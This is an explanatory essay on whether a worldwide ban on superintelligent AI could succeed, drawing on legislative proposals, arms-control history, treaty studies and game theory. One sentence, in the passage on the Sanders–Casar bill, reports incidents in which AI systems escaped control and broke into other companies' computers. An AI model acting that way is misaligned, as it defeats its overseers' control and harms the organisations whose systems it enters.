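# Can a global ban on dangerous AI work? What past technology bans and game theory show

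## What would be banned, and the argument that it cannot be done

A prohibition, or ban, forbids people to make, own or use something, while ordinary regulation keeps it legal but limits how people may make or use it. Governments have often tried to ban technologies, with very uneven results. Countries across the world stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that thin the ozone layer, and armies have largely avoided lasers designed to blind. But bans on alcohol and drugs led to large illegal markets. Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and some legislators have proposed a worldwide ban on the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence. Whether it could work depends a good deal on which of these earlier bans it would resemble.

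AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Chlorine is a textbook example, since it disinfects drinking water but also killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915. Few people would want to ban chlorine itself, so a government that wants to stop gas attacks has to decide exactly what to forbid.

### Four things a ban can forbid

A ban can cover use, possession, an activity or a capability. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of poison gas in war but left states free to stockpile it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned possession and required its parties to destroy their stocks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned an activity, setting off nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water, but let its parties keep their warheads. A ban on a capability covers anything able to do a certain thing, however its makers built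 it. Such a ban is awkward because nobody can see a capability from outside. Somebody has to test for it, and the thing may have to exist before they can.

Training is the automated process that produces an AI model. Engineers run a program that feeds the model vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. They do not write its behavior line by line. Compute is the amount of arithmetic training takes. Lawmakers care about it because the largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which are easier to find than software. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work, though the proposed laws define it differently, some much more broadly.

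A ban on AI could target a particular use, which is what diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have in mind. It could also target possession of chips or of a finished model, large-scale training, or superintelligence itself, however it is built. Current proposals combine these targets.

### The proposals as of December 2026

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which does not specify how its ban would be implemented or enforced. Its signatories, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and ordinary citizens, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in".

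A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The treaty would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and require approval for mid-sized ones. It would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms can produce more capable AI with the same compute. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using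 the AI they already have.

The MIRI draft aims to prevent a capability by banning an activity and a form of possession, both of which inspectors can at least hope to measure. It says the halt could last for decades. It acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. It also says that the political will does not exist. A year ago, it judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken it.

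Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a ban in U.S. law. On September 3, 2026, they announced a "forthcoming" Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They said they were responding to a series of incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control and broken into other companies' computers. They unveiled the bill on September 23, but it still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it, so on that day the bill had been published but not yet introduced.

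The bill that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American diplomats would have to seek the same ban abroad. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

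Two weeks earlier, on September 8, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the draft, and the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. The bill would create criminal offenses, provide for monitoring and restricting the precursors of superintelligence, and oblige the government to negotiate for a global ban. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law.

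More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to ask for support and to urge him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported the government's answer that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was set for November 13. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, also planned to ask the Commons on October 26 for binding restrictions and an international agreement.

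Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), an essay in Time. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, gives the strategic reasoning behind the British plan. A technology that no one can control would strip every state of its sovereignty, whoever built it, so no state has an interest in anyone building it. On that view, Britain should forbid superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states to forbid it everywhere.

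World leaders have mostly asked for less than this. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-hosting company Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and recommended international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these proposals is a prohibition. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, but went further and asked for licenses, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement,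 in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Who opposes a ban, and why

The most powerful opponent is Donald Trump. At the same UN meeting, the American president rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He added that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. For anyone who sees AI this way, a ban would require the leading country to stop before it wins.

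A milder version of the worry comes from people who would accept limits if China did too. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international deal. The best estimate in their favor comes from MIRI researchers who advocate a ban. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't make anyone else stop, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The researchers conclude that a ban has to be global, while their opponents see much the same gap as a reason for America to keep going.

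Others object to the drafting. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a libertarian case against the American bill, on the ground that Sanders and Casar themselves describe current systems as having some of the abilities they want to prohibit. The bill does cover more than superintelligence, including what it calls precursor characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive people or help design weapons. The British government has refused to back Sobel's bill but is "exploring" narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an American group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but declined to endorse their ban and asked for a more measured approach. He does want an enforceable deal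 between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

### The impossibility argument

These objections rest on a more general one that people often make, which is that you can't ban a technology like this. The full argument has four premises.

1. Each state gains by building the technology, whatever the other states do.
2. Too many actors can build it for any agreement to bind them all.
3. Forbidden work looks like permitted work, so nobody can check who is keeping the agreement.
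4. Nobody can punish a great power that breaks it.

In this argument, states have a motive to cheat because they would gain from building the banned AI, and an opportunity because forbidden work resembles permitted work. A great power caught cheating would lose nothing, because great powers face no punishment. There are also many possible builders, so even if the United States and China both honored an agreement, someone else could still build the technology. The argument therefore doesn't need every premise to be fully true. But it depends heavily on the premise that states would gain, because if they didn't want to build the technology, it would hardly matter that inspectors couldn't find it.

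Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes the strongest published version of the argument. Ali Dasdan, a consultant in California, calls it a preliminary working paper and wrote it with AI assistance, so it should be judged on its reasoning. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, yet people still work roughly twice the hours Keynes expected. Dasdan argues that no firm can safely turn its gains into leisure while its rivals turn theirs into output, and that AI developers face the same pressure.

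The argument about AI is that if your rivals hold back, you can take a decisive lead, and perhaps the whole market, by pressing on. If they press on, holding back leaves you behind, possibly for good. Pressing on is the better choice in both cases, so everyone does it, even though everyone would have preferred that all of them held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan adds a large number of players and the lack of any authority able to enforce a bargain, which completes the five conditions that, on this account, make a failure of cooperation structural.

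Dasdan anticipates a good objection. A state that expects to win might prefer the race, in which case there is no shared loss to avoid. Dasdan replies that uncontrolled AI would endanger the winner too, that no one knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last because others can copy or steal the work. But the first point also works against Dasdan, because if winning is a disaster, a state whose rivals have all stopped has little reason to continue. The RUSI commentary makes roughly this argument. The two sides disagree less about the structure of the game than about what governments believe. Dasdan concedes that it is uncertain whether governments and companies weigh the catastrophic risk in their decisions, and holds that if they ignore it, a wasteful race remains, with lower stakes.

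Dasdan then compares AI with the weapons that states have managed to control, at least in part.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military work | Partly possible | Possible, through enrichment levels | Impossible |
| Verification | Facilities are observable | Materials are observable | Software is unobservable |
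| Cost to a builder's reputation | High, a taboo | High, a stigma | Low, building brings prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Warning time | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives for building | Military | Military | Military and economic together |

AI gets the worst rating in all eight rows. The ratings are Dasdan's own judgments, and they overlap, since the first and last rows both say that AI has commercial as well as military value. Some are also debatable. For example, Dasdan estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars but still calls the barriers to entry low, reasoning that many actors can raise that much and that better algorithms keep reducing the cost.

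Most of the table supports the four premises. Strategic value, prestige, the lack of substitutes and the double motive all affect what a state gains by building. Low barriers affect the number of builders. The rows on verification and on separating civilian from military work support the premise that forbidden work looks like permitted work. Dasdan regards that inseparability as the decisive obstacle, because a state could stop military AI only by stopping the AI its economy depends on. The lack of punishment for great powers has no row. Dasdan covers it separately under international anarchy, the absence of a world authority to enforce a treaty. Warning time fits none of the premises and is an additional objection. States took 68 years, from 1925 to 1993, to get from a ban on using chemical weapons to a ban on having them, and supporters of an AI ban do not expect to have that long.

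Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as evidence. Both sides had few drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, but within two years they went from deploying dozens a month to thousands, despite years of international discussion about governing such weapons. Dasdan reasons that if restraint failed for drones, which are physical objects that people can see and count, it will fail worse for software. The case shows how quickly two states at war will match each other, but it is a weaker test of bans because no treaty forbade the drones.

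Dasdan then rejects the usual remedies one by one, including treaties and limits on compute, but stops a little short of "impossible". He sees the most likely route as a consortium of the leading AI powers, combined with chip tracking, a promise by developers to share exceptional profits, and continued safety research. He expects even that combination to leave the problem largely in place.

### The case from history

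Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, had already argued for less pessimism in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Maas finds that states and inventors have held back from technologies that looked promising or even inevitable more often than most people suppose. The essay does not address the game theory.

Some technologies were only delayed. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns kept firearms out for 250 years. Other technologies had serious backers who gave them up. States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons. Treaties ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb,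 about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

Maas thinks people overlook such cases for two reasons. History books mostly cover the weapons that states built, and mention the unbuilt ones only in footnotes, if any record of them exists. And when people do recall an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas grants that cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic infighting explain many of the cases. In a few, however, officials seem to have stopped because of the risks, a treaty, their country's standing abroad or public pressure. Those few cases bear on the claim that a state will always build whatever gives it an advantage.

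It bears much less on the other premises. Most of Maas's examples are decisions by a single government about its own projects, such as cancelling a nuclear-powered aircraft, and these don't require inspecting other countries' projects. Maas also cautions that past restraint came more easily where a technology needed long development with no profitable products along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked it. AI showed these features weakly or not at all in August 2022, even before ChatGPT was released. Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible, and so recommends restraint as a backup strategy worth studying, without promising that it would succeed.

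## What it means for a ban to have worked

Whether past bans worked depends on how success is measured, and there are at least four measures. Participation is the share of states that join a ban. Compliance is the share of those parties that keep its rules. Reduction is how much less of the banned thing exists than would without the ban. Harm avoided is the damage the ban prevents.

Participation and compliance are the easiest to measure, since anyone can count signatures, and inspectors or journalists catch at least some violations. Reduction and harm avoided are harder to measure because they depend on what would have happened without the ban, which nobody can observe.

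An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose 200 states together make 1,000 tonnes of a poisonous solvent a year, and each tonne kills one person. Ten big producers make 900 tonnes, and the other 190 states make 100. A cheaper product has just gone on sale, so the small producers would cut their combined output to 20 tonnes even without a ban. The small producers sign a treaty banning the solvent, but the big producers refuse. Two of the signatories cheat and make 4 tonnes between them. The big producers sell an extra 6 tonnes to customers who can no longer buy the solvent at home.

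World output is now 910 tonnes, only 10 tonnes less than it would have been without the treaty. The treaty's supporters can point to a 9% fall, but most of that would have happened anyway. If customers replace the 10 tonnes cut by the treaty with the new product, and it is half as deadly, the treaty saves five lives a year, while the solvent still kills 910 people.

Suppose instead that the ten big producers sign and the small ones stay out. All ten cheat, and each still makes a third of what it made before.

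| Measure | Only small producers sign | Only big producers sign |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 95% | 5% |
| Compliance | 99% | 0% |
| Reduction | 1% | 65% |
| Lives saved per year | 5 | 300 |

The big producers' treaty looks like a fiasco to anyone who counts signatures and violations, but it saves 60 times as many lives.

It is harder to judge whether a real treaty has worked. By 2022, 164 states had joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million antipersonnel mines, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by the security researchers Scharre and Lamberth (2022). But the United States, Russia and China had not joined, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many governments may have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine,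 that they would leave the treaty.

Sometimes an old forecast can stand in for the counterfactual. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 states to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them now. By that standard the treaty did very well, though the forecasters may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

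### Why good compliance can mean a weak treaty

By the early 1990s a group of political scientists and lawyers, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, had noticed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without other states having to punish them. They concluded that lapses mostly come from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and that discussion and technical help fix them better than sanctions do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but argued that this proved much less than it seemed to.

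They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts about equally few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose which treaties to make. They rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break, so the treaties that exist are mostly ones that states find easy to keep. This is a selection problem, since the treaties available for study exist partly because they were likely to succeed.

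Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They use a simple model to show why deeper treaties need stronger punishment. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more, for a while, by keeping its own tariffs up while the other cut. The only punishment is for the other country to raise its tariffs again. With an interest rate of 5%, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

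If that is right, states that rarely punish each other will sign mostly shallow treaties, and their compliance record will look excellent. The arms treaties of the Cold War fit this fairly well. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues also considered the early cuts in CFCs shallow, though they wrote in 1996, when the phase-out was still under way.

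The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more of its parties, and they cheated on it more. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by nearly 3,000 tons, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% bigger than Japan had announced. In trade, governments strengthened the punishment for violations as they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), they used sanctions once in nearly 50 years. When they replaced it with the World Trade Organization (WTO), they made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

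The START treaty of 1991 is an awkward case for the theory because it cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union that built those warheads no longer existed, so the cut may not have been a real sacrifice. That may be true, but the same answer could explain away nearly any deep treaty that states kept voluntarily. Selection also doesn't show that treaties have no effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein, grants that selection bias is a problem but argues that a treaty can attract states that were inclined to comply and still hold them to their promises later.

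Most governments have no prospect of building superintelligence, so a worldwide ban would change almost nothing about what they do. The United States and China would have to change their behavior drastically, and without them even 150 signatures would be little evidence that the ban had worked.

### Do treaties change what states do?

Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law at York University in Toronto, led the first systematic attempt to combine measurements of treaties' effects, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the researchers searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* reports that only about 82 of these gave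 enough detail for their results to be combined, and that those covered 53 treaties. The review left out agreements between just two countries, which excluded most arms deals between the United States and the Soviet Union.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their goals, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Some may have done harm. The studies it reviews linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

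Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this, but the evidence is limited. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the other 28, so the finding outside trade and finance compares two treaties that had enforcement with 31 that didn't. Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties did well with or without enforcement.

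The timing of the effects is also odd. Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the date a state signed, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from the date the treaty took legal force. Hoffman infers that treaties work by socializing governments during the negotiations. But selection would produce the same pattern, because a government that has already decided to change its policy has good reason to sign.

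An earlier study suggests caution about the good news too. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) used 94 statistical models from 16 published studies to test whether membership in GATT or the WTO "affected" outcomes that have little or nothing to do with trade rules. The models found an effect 34% of the time, when chance alone should produce about 5% at the usual threshold. They gave similar false positives for membership in a minor wildlife treaty. Countries that join treaties differ from those that don't in ways these models fail to capture. So it would be unwise to rely on the review's findings that GATT reduced child labor and that the children's rights convention increased it.

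A treaty may have an effect even if studies haven't found one. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties have had too little rigorous study. Bans are especially hard to study statistically, because researchers need to compare states that do the forbidden thing with states that don't. Regression can't measure the effect of the ban on weapons on the moon, for example, because no state has put weapons there.

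### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth review the history case by case and call an attempt successful if it restrained how states developed, built, deployed or used a weapon. This standard is closer to compliance than to reduction, since it doesn't require an estimate of what states would have done otherwise. But it also includes tacit restraint without a treaty, such as the American and Soviet decisions in the 1970s not to deploy neutron bombs.

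Their list has 44 entries, running from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They rate 25 as successful or generally successful, 6 as failures, and 6 as short-lived or eventually collapsing. Three had partial success, newer technology overtook one, and nobody knows how three turned out. The success rate among the 41 cases with a known result is 61%.

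The 61% success rate doesn't give the odds that the next ban will work, because the list isn't a random sample and the ratings are judgments. Four of the successes kept weapons out of places where few generals wanted them: the moon, the seabed, Antarctica and, for weapons of mass destruction, space. Chemical weapons account for four entries, the failed ban of 1899 and three later successes. SALT counts as a success, although Downs and colleagues judged it shallow. Both verdicts can be right, because the two superpowers kept to limits that required them to give up little.

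The survey is more useful for its criteria, which build on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. To work, arms control has to be both desirable and feasible. States find it desirable when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, and Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states that have them won't give them up because nothing else does what they do. Gas also has some military value, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. Most states still refrain from using it, partly because of the suffering it causes and partly because the other side could retaliate with gas.

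A ban's feasibility depends on whether it is clear what is prohibited, whether states can comply in practice, whether they can see what others are doing, and how many must agree. A flat rule such as "no gas" has usually held up better than one that allows a weapon in some circumstances, like the rules on submarine warfare that broke down in both world wars. Complicated treaties can work when they have only two parties and apply in peacetime. Formal inspections are not always necessary, since satellites can count missile silos, for example. Legal force has mattered surprisingly little. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement to limit exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has worked reasonably well without it.

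Scharre and Lamberth drew up the criteria after they knew how the cases had turned out, so it is partly by design that the criteria fit. Their rule that simple bans do better seems to conflict with the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, which they rate as generally successful despite long lists of exceptions. They reply that these treaties look simple because the drafters hid the exceptions in the definitions. This may well be true, but the rule has not been tested much if counterexamples can be reinterpreted to fit it.

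They apply the criteria only to military AI, and conclude that banning all of it would be like banning industrialization in the late 19th century, but that a ban on a specific use might work. For a technology still under development, they advise defining the ban by a weapon's purpose, because technical details will change in ways negotiators can't foresee.

### How long bans last

The American technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a gloomier conclusion by looking at how long bans survive. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, an undated essay in The Technium on his own site, he searched the last thousand years for cases in which a nation, culture or religious group had officially forbidden a specific technology, and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, including Ming China's ban on ocean-going exploration ships and an Italian ban on silk reeling, but more recent bans ended much sooner.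 Kelly infers that bans expire faster as technology speeds up, and that prohibiting a technology only postpones it.

But Kelly's chart includes only bans that have ended. On a chart drawn in 2006, for example, a ban that began in 1990 could appear only if it had lasted less than 16 years. Suppose half the bans in every century last 10 years and half last 100. By 2006, all the bans from 1850 would be over, and their average length would be 55 years. Of the bans from 1950, only the short ones would be over, so their average would be 10 years. The chart would show bans getting shorter even though the mix of short and long bans had stayed the same.

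Statisticians usually keep unfinished cases in the data and record that they have lasted *at least* so many years. The ban on weapons in Antarctica would then count as 67 years so far, and the Biological Weapons Convention as more than half a century, with some violations. Neither can appear on Kelly's chart. The lengths of finished bans are also sometimes uncertain. Kelly says Japan's prohibition of guns lasted a century, while Scharre and Lamberth say it lasted about 250 years.

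Kelly argues more convincingly that a technology that one country bans will thrive in another and eventually return. Kelly's definition includes bans by a single nation or religious group, so the list is good evidence about local bans but weaker evidence about a worldwide one. It also doesn't show what the bans achieved while they lasted, which Kelly concedes is a much harder question.

### Encryption, and what a few cases can prove

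Most people who argue about governing AI rely on far fewer than 40 cases. They usually compare AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organization RAND, examines all four. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already citing them, and partly because they differ from one another. Choosing cases this way is sensible for checking popular analogies, but it can't show how often attempts at control succeed.

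The Internet was never banned, so it provides little evidence about whether bans work. Genetic engineering provides examples of both success and failure. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in 1975. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite Chinese regulations and public warnings from other scientists. Some researchers had known about the work and did not stop it.

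Vermeer attributes the difference largely to consensus. The biologists of the 1970s were a small group who agreed on the danger and were arguing about laboratory safety. Editing embryos raised ethical questions, and far more people disagreed about them. AI looked closer to the embryo case in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments and the industry, including many of the signatories, ignored it.

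Of the four, the attempt to restrict encryption is the closest to a ban on software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until the 1970s governments did almost all the work on it. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would soon be unable to read them. It tried and failed to get the foundation to stop funding the research. It also warned the organizers of a scientific symposium that their meeting would break arms export rules. The warning led to bad press and hearings in Congress.

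In 1979 the agency talked to the academics instead, and they agreed on a limited security review of new research. For the next two decades the government classified encryption as a munition. Companies could export products above a certain strength only if they set aside a spare key for the authorities. But banks, hospitals and online shops increasingly needed strong encryption, and American software firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals without such limits. In 1996 the National Academies concluded in a report that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks. Court cases over free speech weakened the rules further, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of them.

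The controls succeeded on some measures. American companies complied to a considerable degree, and Vermeer thinks the rules very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But the people the NSA worried about most could still get it, so the controls probably prevented little of the harm they were meant to prevent. They also caused harm, because engineers satisfied the rules by building deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards. Security researchers were still finding holes left by it in 2015 and 2023.

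The US rule on encryption covered only exports. It let Americans use strong encryption at home and did not bind foreign companies. Its failure is therefore good evidence that a single state can't contain software that others are free to write, but much weaker evidence about a treaty that covers all the main producers.

A few hand-picked cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The pause before Asilomar, for example, refutes the claim that researchers never hold back from promising work. But four cases are too few to isolate a cause. Vermeer compares the technologies on four traits: whether they pose security or safety risks, whether they are dual-use, whether the field is hard to enter, and whether there are physical materials to control. Even if each answer were yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations and only four cases.

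Nuclear technology and encryption are both risky and dual-use, but governments controlled nuclear technology far better. A bomb is expensive to develop and requires uranium or plutonium that inspectors can track, while encryption is cheap and consists mostly of mathematics. The comparison can't show whether the expense or the trackable material mattered more. That is a serious gap for AI, because training the largest models takes scarce and costly chips, but once the weights are public, copying them is as easy as copying encryption software.

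## Stable equilibrium, or when states keep a ban because others do

In one of several games that rival states can find themselves in, each state would rather keep a ban as long as the others keep it too. The argument that a ban is impossible is based on a different game, in which each state gains by building the forbidden technology whatever the others do. If states are in that game, keeping the ban isn't in their own interest, and somebody has to force them to do it.

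### Four games

If two states can each hold back from building something or race to build it, there are four possible outcomes. Each state has a payoff for each outcome, a number for how good or bad that outcome is for it.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | Restraint | Sucker |
| State races | Temptation | Both race |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. If mutual restraint is an equilibrium, a ban can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside authority.

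Dasdan describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race, even though both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates the dilemma with nuclear weapons. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a state that has one can take 2 from a rival that doesn't. If only one state builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses the 1 it spent. Each state does better by building, whether its rival builds (−1 instead of −2) or not (1 instead of 0), so both build and end up poorer than if neither had.

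In a stag hunt, each side prefers to keep the ban if the other keeps it and to break it if the other breaks it. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, and both sides prefer restraint. The essay treats the *use* of nuclear weapons as a stag hunt. If neither side strikes, both get 0. A state that attacks a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and gets −2, so it has no reason to attack. But if it knows the rival is about to strike, it gets −4 by striking too and −5 by waiting, because its own attack destroys some of the rival's missiles.

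In two other games, states have less to negotiate. In deadlock, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so neither wants a ban. In harmony, each side would hold back even if the other raced, so a ban would hold without enforcement.

### How dangerous superintelligence has to be

The essay's model of the AI race assumes that the first side to build superintelligence wins if it keeps control of it. Winning is worth W. With probability p, the builder loses control, which is a disaster for both sides and has the negative value D. If nobody builds it, nothing changes and both sides get 0.

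A state whose rival holds back can stay at 0, or it can build and expect (1 − p) × W − p × |D|, where |D| is the size of the disaster without its minus sign. Mutual restraint is stable when that gamble is worth less than 0, which happens when

p > W / (W + |D|)

If winning is worth 10, losing to the rival −10 and disaster −90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the risk of disaster.

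| Chance of disaster | Temptation | Restraint | Both race | Sucker | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | −45 | −50 | Stag hunt |

At 5%, a state gains by racing whatever its rival does, as in the impossibility argument. At 20%, it would lose 10 by racing against a rival that has stopped. It should still race if the rival is racing, because it gets −18 by racing and −26 by holding back. The rival will build the AI anyway, and in this model holding back alone doesn't make it safer.

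A state in the 20% case therefore has to guess what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth −26 × (1 − q), and racing is worth −10 × q − 18 × (1 − q). It should hold back only if q is at least about 44%, the point where the two are equal. With an 11% chance of disaster, just above the threshold, it would need to be 90% sure that the rival will hold back. With a 50% chance of disaster, it would need to be only 11% sure. A government that thinks the danger barely exceeds the threshold can therefore agree to a ban, but even a small suspicion that its rival will race would give it reason to race too.

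The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. If America knows that China has stopped, the harm of a Chinese win has no bearing on what America should do, though people who say America can't stop often point to it. That harm does affect how confident America must be that China has stopped. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, the required confidence in the 20% case would rise from 44% to 71%. Fear of defeat is therefore a better argument for careful inspections than for the claim that no ban could be stable.

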